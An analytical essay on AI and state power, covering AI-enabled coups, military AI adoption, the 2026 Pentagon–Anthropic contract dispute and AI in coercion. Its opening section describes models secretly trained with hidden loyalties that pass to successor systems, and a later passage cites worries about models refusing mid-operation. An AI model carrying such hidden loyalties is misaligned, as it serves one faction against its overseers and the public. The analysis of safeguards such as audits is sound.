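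1. Even dictators need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse.
2. AI systems and robots may become able to do their work.
3. Someone could make those systems loyal to one person or a small group.
4. That person or group could then seize power, or keep it, without winning anyone else over.

The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers.

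The first premise is true, but refusal has often failed as a safeguard. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and officials in Xinjiang filled the camps. Refusal protects mature democracies better because soldiers there are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Civilian work offers some early evidence for the second premise. Asia Times reports that the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, plans to automate a million working hours a year after losing nearly 40% of its staff. That is the work of about 560 people at 1,800 hours each. But a ruler would benefit long before automation was complete, because someone who needs 500 trusted officers instead of 50,000 can choose them more carefully and pay them better.

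As for the third premise, a head of state could openly demand that military AI obey him, citing his position as commander-in-chief, or the head of an AI company could secretly have its models trained to serve himself. If those models helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that the army buys. Forethought accepts that such hidden loyalties were crude and easy to discover in 2025, but expects them to become harder to find as AI does more of the work of building AI.

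### Robots, rival institutions and AI that obeys the law

Taking a capital requires physical force, and most of the ground robots that Ukraine has sent into battle still have human operators. Forethought argues, however, that a few battalions have been enough for past coups if they could keep other units from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control or hack only part of an automated army. Forethought also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Capability is a bigger obstacle than cost, because no robot can yet do everything an infantry soldier does.

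*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, argues that robot soldiers would follow orders that people would balk at, and that states may be able to identify and destroy dissenters cheaply. One commenter objected that no number of robots can secure a mine against a hostile population unless the ruler is willing to kill or displace the people around it. Another replied that a ruler needs less consent once machines do the work. If both are right, the threat from robot soldiers depends heavily on how much of the economy machines run, because a government that still needs its people's labour and taxes has to bargain with them, while one that lives off automated industry could choose mass killing instead.

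Courts, legislatures, other companies and other branches of the armed forces will also have AI, and could use it to detect and resist a coup. Forethought agrees that a coup would be hard if everyone had similar systems, but expects the best systems to become concentrated through rising costs, faster progress at the leading company or a government takeover. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Eight companies agreed to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes it harder for one supplier to control all the AI there. Unreleased models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography gave insiders abilities that outsiders lacked, but two rival companies had such models.

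Developers could also build systems that refuse illegal orders, as Forethought recommends. Such a system might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, whose family can be threatened. Forethought also recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties and military command structures in which no single person controls enough machines for a coup. Companies can also write limits into their contracts, as Anthropic tried to do for mass surveillance of Americans. Refusing illegal orders is harder in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is and a system has to follow someone's interpretation. A leader can also weaken elections and courts through legal steps that a law-abiding machine would carry out, such as prosecuting only opponents.

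Training a system to obey the law does not prove that it will. The judge in the Los Angeles case heard that the government trains its agents to follow the law, but found a "mountain of evidence" that they did not. She could check body-camera footage and text messages. Checking an AI system would require comparable records, kept where the leader it serves could not delete them. Its training would also have to be outside that leader's control, because whoever can retrain the system can change which orders it refuses.

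## How states adopt military AI and depend on private companies

A defence ministry can sign a contract for an AI model in weeks, but the model is of little military use until someone has connected it to the force's data, tested it, trained people to use it and changed their jobs to fit. A country can acquire a technology first and still fall behind in using it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, but by 1941 Japan could send six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor together, while the Royal Navy still used its carriers mostly in ones and twos.

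### What it takes to absorb a technology

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory predicts who will benefit from a military innovation based on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. The cost depends on the unit price and on whether civilian buyers share the expense of development. Horowitz expects an organisation to change more easily if it spends heavily on experiments, defines its main task broadly and is young enough that few internal groups can block reform.

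| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Spreads quickly, so early adopters soon lose their lead | Favours young or flexible organisations, even poor ones |
| Expensive | Favours rich states, even slow-moving ones | Few succeed, and they keep their lead longest |

Carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise around aircraft. Suicide bombing cost little, but Horowitz found that older armed groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many newer ones did.

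Military AI systems differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Drone guidance modules are cheap and easy to learn, so both armies fighting in Ukraine soon had them. A frontier model costs more to develop than most defence ministries could afford by far, but commercial customers cover most of that cost, and an army can pay to use the model. Software that joins a whole command's sensors, supplies and plans is harder to adopt, because offices lose exclusive control of their data and officers lose tasks that used to define their jobs. In a 2018 essay on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon. He expected countries' leads to be short where civilian industry drives the technology.

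The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Nobody has a good measure of an army's capacity for change, so analysts may wait to see who wins and then credit the winner with more of it. Still, the theory implies that a government that already has the money and the AI models, as the United States does, should try to improve its army's capacity for change.

### The American push for speed

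Pete Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 was largely aimed at organisational resistance. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written in law. An office that refuses a data request from the Department of War's chief AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. Exercises that make no serious use of AI will have their funding reviewed. Hegseth also told the AI office to measure how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions, and to base future spending mainly on those measures. Use is much easier to measure than help, so the rule could direct money to a popular chatbot rather than a planning tool that 50 people badly need.

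Hegseth wrote in a memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to do what people intend. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat obstacles in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

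The memo's best-known rule requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this a main criterion for buying models, so suppliers that cannot meet it will struggle to win contracts. The rule makes sense if models improve so quickly that a year-old one is a handicap. But the 30 days begin when a company releases a model, whether or not anyone has found out how it fails at military work.

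President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June 2026, extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. It has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial and open-source technology, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability of commanders and agency heads. Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 also mandates deployment within a month. The text the White House released calls only for access to the most advanced models "without delay", so the 30-day figure appears to come from Hegseth's memo.

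Hegseth had also ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including one for drone swarms, one for combat simulation and one for AI agents that help to manage battles. Their first demonstrations were due by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed this deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. One of the seven, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use, but without a statement from the department, outsiders cannot tell whether the combat-related projects were late, secret or failing.

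### Who tests the models

The best public account of how the military tests AI models comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the government excluded it from Pentagon work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), cloud companies and the Pentagon both test each new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

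On 1 May 2026 the department went from one supplier of frontier models on its most secret networks to eight. Kane and Chaudhry worry about its capacity because, they say, it did not add testers, equipment or lawyers to match. If each supplier released a model every two months, the department would have 48 models a year to test. If each test took 30 days, its testers would be working on about four models at any time.

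Each military use also needs its own test, because a model that summarises cables well may still produce made-up coordinates. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries without a failure. A computer can run those in hours, but if an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer, the checking takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks for one person. A small team could check one use within 30 days, but not dozens.

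NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint that it named no office responsible for assurance is therefore a little too sweeping. Their criticism about money is stronger, because the memorandum calls for a range on which to test AI for national security only if Congress funds it. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, add that competition with other states can make institutions less willing to spend time on evaluation.

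### Wide use and mixed results

By September 2026 more than half of the department's personnel had used GenAI.mil. Most of them had only Google's Gemini until 31 August, when the department added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The number of users shows that access is easy, but it is little evidence of whether units fight or plan any better.

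When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the leaders of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, took data scientists out of a separate building and seated them beside the officers running the operation. The officers described a problem, and the data scientists had 24 hours to produce a rough working tool. According to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), they built about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One read the many diplomatic cables coming in from the State Department and picked out those about access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

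Adoption-capacity theory would predict this result. The command already had the Maven Smart System, and the new element was where people sat and whom they worked for. However, the figures come from the command's own chief data and AI officer, who gave no error rate for the summaries. Only some of the apps were still in use by November, which is understandable for tools built in a day, but it means the count of 33 overstates the command's long-term gain.

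Other officials have been less enthusiastic. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a technical adviser to army intelligence, as saying that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". He probably meant judging what an opponent is doing or planning, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already sends out machine-made reports, though these may only describe what is in an image. An air force official at the same event found AI most useful in personnel and logistics work and called it an aid to people, not a replacement for them.

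### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into mechanisation, "informatization" (linking forces through computer networks) and "intelligentization", in which AI helps at every level from supply to command. A 2019 government white paper described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon. Intelligentization is an ambition, and Chinese officers use the term loosely.

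Procurement notices are good evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) is trying to buy. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies won many of them, but so did universities and small private firms. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek's language models and only one mentioning Alibaba's. It also reported a claim by researchers in Xi'an that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.

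A tender shows that some office wanted a product, but not that a brigade uses it. The Xi'an researchers' speed is also not evidence that the assessments were good. The PLA may well have a gap between user numbers and military results, as the Pentagon does with GenAI.mil.

In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), CSET's Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese officers and scholars and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and systems that commanders would not trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data, and American export controls have made the best chips harder to get. Xi Jinping has also removed many senior commanders, which makes it risky for an officer to champion an experiment that might fail. Some of the articles may exaggerate the problems to win bigger budgets, but American officials complain about several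 of the same ones.

A Chinese developer that objected to a military use of its AI would have little means of preventing it, which gives the People's Liberation Army (PLA) an advantage in dealing with suppliers. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a PLA laboratory can run one without asking the company or telling it what the model is for. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state's intelligence work.

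### Russia, Israel, Britain and middle powers

Russia has adopted AI mainly under the pressure of war. Its most successful products, such as the homing software on the Molniya drone, are cheap and need little reorganisation. Kronshtadt's ambitious drone swarm never reached the front. In 2025 the government set up a separate branch for unmanned systems to spread what front-line units had learned. Russia still depends on foreign electronics, including the Nvidia computers in its V2U drones.

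Israel can adapt unusually well because conscripts and reservists move constantly between intelligence units and technology companies. It also rents much of its computing from American firms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. Microsoft could do this because the work ran on its machines. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data.

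Britain has been slower to adopt military AI than its ambitious plans suggest. Its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which would connect sensors, commanders and weapons and cost more than £1 billion. Earlier that year, a parliamentary defence committee had found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric about AI and the reality.

Smaller and middle-sized powers usually have to choose between a better foreign product and one they control. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its own headquarters, only six months after setting out what it needed. France instead signed an agreement with Mistral, a French developer whose models its forces can run on French computers. European law leaves such choices to national governments because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin 2026, *Top Pentagon official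 dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). A government that rents from an American company also depends on the American government, which can tell that company whom it may serve.

### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 even the United States, home to most of the leading developers, found that it depended on a company it could not fully direct. The California court's order gives a largely uncontested account of the dispute. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

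During discussions about GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Better models might remove that objection. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", a problem that better models would make worse.

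Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

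Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and US Central Command used Claude to help generate targets. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei, with whom he was still discussing contract language.

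Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that one of its executives had questioned the military's use of Claude during an operation. He later said the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits if the department called for permission in real time. The judge found no evidence that the company had sought control beyond its terms of use. Both sides agreed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation cited in the memo.

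### Conflicting rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let the government exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, only one use of either law had been publicly reported before the dispute.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the law it invoked. Congress wrote that law to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own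 suppliers, but she objected to the wider penalties.

The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which also rejected the claim of retaliation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

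Lin had focused on whether Anthropic could or would sabotage Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas stressing another danger, "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation. This could happen even if the supplier had no remote access, because a model can refuse a request as a result of its training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box".

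The worry about refusals is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model. Testers can check for refusals before they approve a model, and a headquarters can keep a second model ready. To justify excluding Anthropic in particular, the government must also argue that a company opposed to certain uses is more likely to build models that refuse them. That is plausible for future models, but the government offered little evidence of it for the Claude models it had already used and praised.

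Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, while Lin's order blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that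 contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case. The forecast rests on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

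### From one supplier to eight

The phase-out shows how dependent the Pentagon had become on Anthropic. In early March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products. By 10 September, Constantin reported, 90% of the classified AI work had moved off Claude, leaving a tenth still to move. The lawsuits may account for part of the delay. Other agencies wanted more of Anthropic's technology. The National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber abilities, by the spring, and in June *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies clamouring for it.

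The Pentagon has eight suppliers on the most secret networks, so it can replace any one of them more easily. Replacement still takes time, because staff have to retest every tool and rewrite the instructions they had tuned to the old model. To reduce this work, Hegseth's memo requires systems whose parts another company can swap without the main contractor's help.

Competition among models also does not reduce dependence on the software around them. Transportation Command built its wartime apps inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and the command's chief data and AI officer said there was "not much else" on the market that could do the job. If Palantir raised its prices or objected to a mission, having eight interchangeable models would not help much.

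NSPM-11 turned the government's position in the dispute into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Running open-weight models on government computers would be the most complete way to prevent companies from disabling them, but agencies would have to use somewhat weaker models.

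A contract cannot guarantee that a company's engineers will cooperate. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven after thousands of its employees protested. In 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers had agreed to supply the Pentagon.

### Who should set the limits

The government holds that elected leaders should decide how a country uses force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but citizens have no similar power over the head of a software company. Commanders also need to know that their tools will work. If eight suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer might discover during a battle that the plan depended on a model whose maker prohibited that use. And if a single company had the best model, it could set national policy through its terms of service.

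Anthropic's principle is that a supplier may refuse to provide its product for uses it thinks are unsafe or wrong. The developer often knows best how its model fails, so its warning that a model is not ready to choose targets should be taken as seriously as an engineer's warning about a bridge. People in a free society do not normally have to sell their work for purposes they believe are wrong. Refusal matters most when the state uses its power against its own citizens, because mass surveillance can weaken the elections and protests that citizens use to hold the state to account. "Any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard if the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

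The two principles conflict less than the public statements of February 2026 suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. If a contract contains a limit, an elected government can still refuse it and buy elsewhere. The government has a stronger objection to having to telephone the company during an operation, because that would give an executive a say in a particular use of force. It has a much weaker case for punishing a company's refusal with anything beyond the loss of the contract. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic did not make the military's software more reliable, and it gave other suppliers a reason to keep quiet about faults in theirs.

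Congress could regulate the two contested uses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, by statute instead of leaving them to contracts. Elected representatives would then set the rules, which would answer the government's objection to companies setting them through terms of service. A statute would also bind the Pentagon whichever of its eight suppliers it used, whereas Anthropic's refusal can restrict only the use of its own models.

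## Whether AI makes a state better at coercion

Governments spend heavily on military AI partly because they expect opponents to give way to a stronger state. That expectation rests on a short argument:

1. AI increases the harm a state can do to an opponent.
2. AI also lowers the cost of fighting for that state.
3. Opponents are more likely to believe a threat that would be cheap to carry out.
4. An opponent that expects more harm, and is surer of it, is more likely to yield.

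Each step sounds reasonable, but the last one ignores what the opponent expects to happen after it yields.

### More harm at a lower cost

American forces did Iran a great deal of harm in a short time. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026), in *Losing the War of the Future*, counts more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or about 330 a day. Planners used AI to rank targets and to decide which aircraft and weapons to send, and they often redirected aircraft in mid-flight. It is harder to establish how much AI added to the harm. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew roughly 40,000 strikes in 43 days without language models, though it had far more aircraft and the two counts may use different definitions of a strike.

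The claim about cost is weaker. Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. The attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including a $300 million radar plane that the United States cannot replace for years. Scharre estimates that American forces also used up about half of their Patriot missiles and 50 to 80% of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. AI can save a headquarters time and staff, but it does much less to reduce the losses an opponent inflicts by hitting back. A state that has fired half its interceptors is also less able to threaten anyone else until it builds more.

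If AI does make fighting cheaper, it can turn a bluff into a believable threat. Suppose a state would gain 10 units in reputation by carrying out a threat, but the attack would cost it 15. The opponent can guess that the state is bluffing. If AI cuts the cost to 5, the state would gain by attacking, so the opponent has to take the threat seriously. The political scientist Amy Zegart made a similar case about drones in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2020), arguing that a state can keep up a cheap fight for a long time.

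An opponent also learns less from a threat that is easy to make. A leader who sends 100,000 soldiers abroad commits a lot of money and puts many lives at risk, so the opponent learns that the dispute matters to that leader. Sending drones reveals much less about whether the leader would keep fighting once losses mounted. This hardly matters against an opponent that cannot hit back, but it does against Iran, which could.

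### Why yielding has to bring safety

Schelling argued that a threat must come with an assurance that the opponent will not be attacked if it obeys. That assurance is less credible when the state making the threat would lose less by using force. Suppose the same state would gain 8 units by attacking an opponent that had already obeyed, for example by destroying its remaining missiles. If the attack involved losses of 15, the state would do better not to attack, so the opponent could safely obey. If the losses were only 5, the state would do better to attack. Smaller losses therefore make an attack more likely whether the opponent refuses or complies.

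The target's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *H* be the harm an attack would do, *S* the stake (what the target must give up), *r* the chance of being attacked if it refuses and *c* the chance if it complies. Refusing costs the target *rH* on average, and complying costs it *cH* + *S*. It yields when complying is cheaper, that is, when

(*r* − *c*) × *H* > *S*

| Chance of attack if it refuses | Chance of attack if it complies | Harm | Difference × harm | Stake | Result |
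|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 30 | Yields |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Resists |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 200 | 40 | 30 | Yields |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Any | 0 | 30 | Resists |

In one example, the target yields when it expects a 0.5 chance of attack if it resists and a 0.1 chance if it obeys. When those chances rise to 0.9 and 0.7, it resists, although the attacker is stronger and readier to strike, because obeying now reduces the chance of attack by only 0.2 instead of 0.4. An attacker that can double the harm from an attack may still get its way. But if the target expects the same attack whatever it does, no amount of harm will make it yield.

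The inequality describes punishment. Denial, which Pape found to be the more effective kind of coercion, reduces what the target gains by holding out. If the attacker has an 80% chance of taking the disputed thing anyway, the target has only a 20% chance of keeping it, so holding out for a stake of 30 is worth 6. A target facing chances of 0.9 and 0.7 would then yield, since 20 is more than 6. AI should therefore help a coercer most where it helps to defeat the target's plan.

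AI could also help a coercer without making its strikes faster, by helping it choose what to demand and check whether its opponent has complied. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that models will infer what a government said in private from unprotected information. A coercer that knew which demands its opponent would fight over could ask for slightly less. Better surveillance might also make compliance safer, because a coercer that can see its opponent has obeyed has less reason to attack out of suspicion.

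### What Iran conceded

Iran had grounds to doubt that concessions would bring safety. The ceasefire that ended its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025 lasted until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began a bombing campaign that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A government whose leader has just been killed may well conclude that its attackers want to remove it even if it signs an agreement.

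Iran responded with coercion of its own by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. This gave it a way to hurt the United States and its partners without winning a battle. A ceasefire stopped the bombing on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports.

The clearest Iranian concession came two months later. On 17 June President Trump signed an agreement under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium, the material closest to bomb grade. In exchange the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Associated Press' *US officials reveal details of Iran agreement after days of secrecy* reported that the American draft secured toll-free passage through the strait for only 60 days. Ships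 had paid no toll before the war. Tehran would also benefit from the release of $6 billion in frozen assets, according to a U.S. official cited in Gambrell and Boak's *U.S. official says $6 billion in frozen Iranian assets will be released* (2026).

Fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States renewed the blockade six days later. By October it was unclear whether the United States still insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026). In November Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad, as International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported, and the talks stalled over the stockpile.

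In early December Iran was still asking the United States to move first. Under its two-day plan, Washington would ease the blockade or release some frozen assets. Iran would then reopen the strait, resume direct talks and invite international inspectors to discuss access to its damaged nuclear sites. Trump has said publicly that he no longer needs a deal, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Two Demands From the U.S. to Return to Direct Negotiations* (2026). Nine months after the first strikes, the strait was closed, and Iran had agreed once to dilute its uranium but still had a stockpile to bargain over.

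This outcome fits the case where the target resists because complying is unsafe. One Iranian proposal, which Trump rejected, would have ended the war with a guarantee that Israel and the United States would not attack again, according to Dawn's *Iranian proposal rejected by Trump would open Hormuz strait before nuclear talks*. The demand that Washington move first probably reflects the same worry. Threatening more strikes makes refusing more dangerous but doesn't make complying safer. Denial was also incomplete, because bombing can bury a uranium stockpile but not remove it.

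The timing of the June agreement suggests that AI-assisted targeting did little to bring it about. Iran signed after two months of blockade, not at the height of the bombing. A blockade suits coercion because the other side can see when it has been lifted. The earlier strikes may still have contributed, since Iran knew they could resume.

The war achieved more as brute force than as coercion, because American and Israeli strikes destroyed much of Iran's conventional force. Some analysts therefore reject the claim that Iran won just by having its government survive. The war can't show whether AI helped a little, because there is no similar war without AI to compare it with. But it is strong evidence that fast, large-scale strikes are not enough to make a determined government give in.

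### The capture of Maduro

The US seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 succeeded because it did not depend on his consent. American warships had gathered in the Caribbean for months while Washington pressed him to leave, but he stayed. He could hardly expect to be safe once he gave up power, because American prosecutors had charged him with drug trafficking and the US government was offering $50 million for help in arresting him. American forces then raided Caracas and flew him to New York to face trial.

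There is little public evidence about AI's role in the Venezuela raid. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) lists Venezuela among the places where armed forces have used AI in real operations. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir's software, but did not report what the model did. It could plausibly have been used to sort intelligence about the target's guards and movements. However, American special forces found and killed Osama bin Laden in 2011 without language models, so the success of the Venezuela raid is weak evidence that AI was decisive.

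Brute force against one leader can help coerce the next. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and Trump warned her publicly that she might fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Her government soon began to work with Washington on oil sales. Unlike Iran's leaders, she had reason to think the United States would leave her in office if she obeyed.

### A decisive lead

The most ambitious claim about AI and coercion is that the leading state will become so strong that resisting it is pointless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). If AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, the state with the best AI could fit decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years routed a large Iraqi army and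 lost a few hundred people. A state with such a lead might only need to demonstrate it to make other states give in.

How long a lead would have to be depends on how much AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on detecting submarines ten times faster, and warn that no institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade". At that pace, a three-month lead in AI would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. Scharre cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that opponents were on average less than three years apart in military technology. A three-month lead would therefore produce only an ordinary gap, and a 20-year gap would take a two-year lead. The leading state would also lose some of the gain while factories built the new weapons and soldiers learned to use them.

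A short lead matters more if abilities arrive in jumps. The OpenAI paper's example is military planning. Suppose a tempting supply route turns out to be a trap at the twelfth decision after a commander takes it. A planner that can reliably judge consequences ten decisions ahead will take the route, while one that can judge them fourteen ahead will avoid it and can set such traps for others. Improving from ten decisions to fourteen therefore changes the result, though the same-sized improvement from six to ten does not. Nobody yet knows how common such thresholds are in war.

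The paper also considers "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary only in narrow areas. In February 2026 it listed threats to encryption among the advances that could upset deterrence. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed ten months later are the best evidence so far of such an advance, though neither company was the only one with the capability for long.

A decisive lead in AI would help with brute force more reliably than with coercion. A state that could disarm its opponent at will would struggle to promise credibly that it wouldn't, so the opponent might see no safety in obeying. The opponent might still give in if it was sure to lose either way, because resisting would only add to the damage. A large but incomplete lead may be the worst position for coercion, because it frightens the opponent without convincing it that resistance is hopeless.

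### Cheap drones and copied models

Scharre argues that AI and drones are helping weaker states catch up. His reasons are that cheap drones rely on civilian parts the United States can't keep from its rivals, and that it has been slow to build such drones itself. He says Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. Ukraine also sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with drone boats and missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls this an age of "precise mass", in which even minor powers and armed groups can field accurate weapons in large numbers.

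AI models spread too, because Chinese companies train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced cyber abilities of the time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. Scharre concludes that the United States will have no lasting technological advantage, and that which armed force adopts AI best will matter more than which country invents it.

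If he is right, stronger states will find coercion harder. A weak state that can hit bases and ships can inflict heavier losses on an attacker, so threats to attack it become less believable. It can also make threats, as Iran did in the strait.

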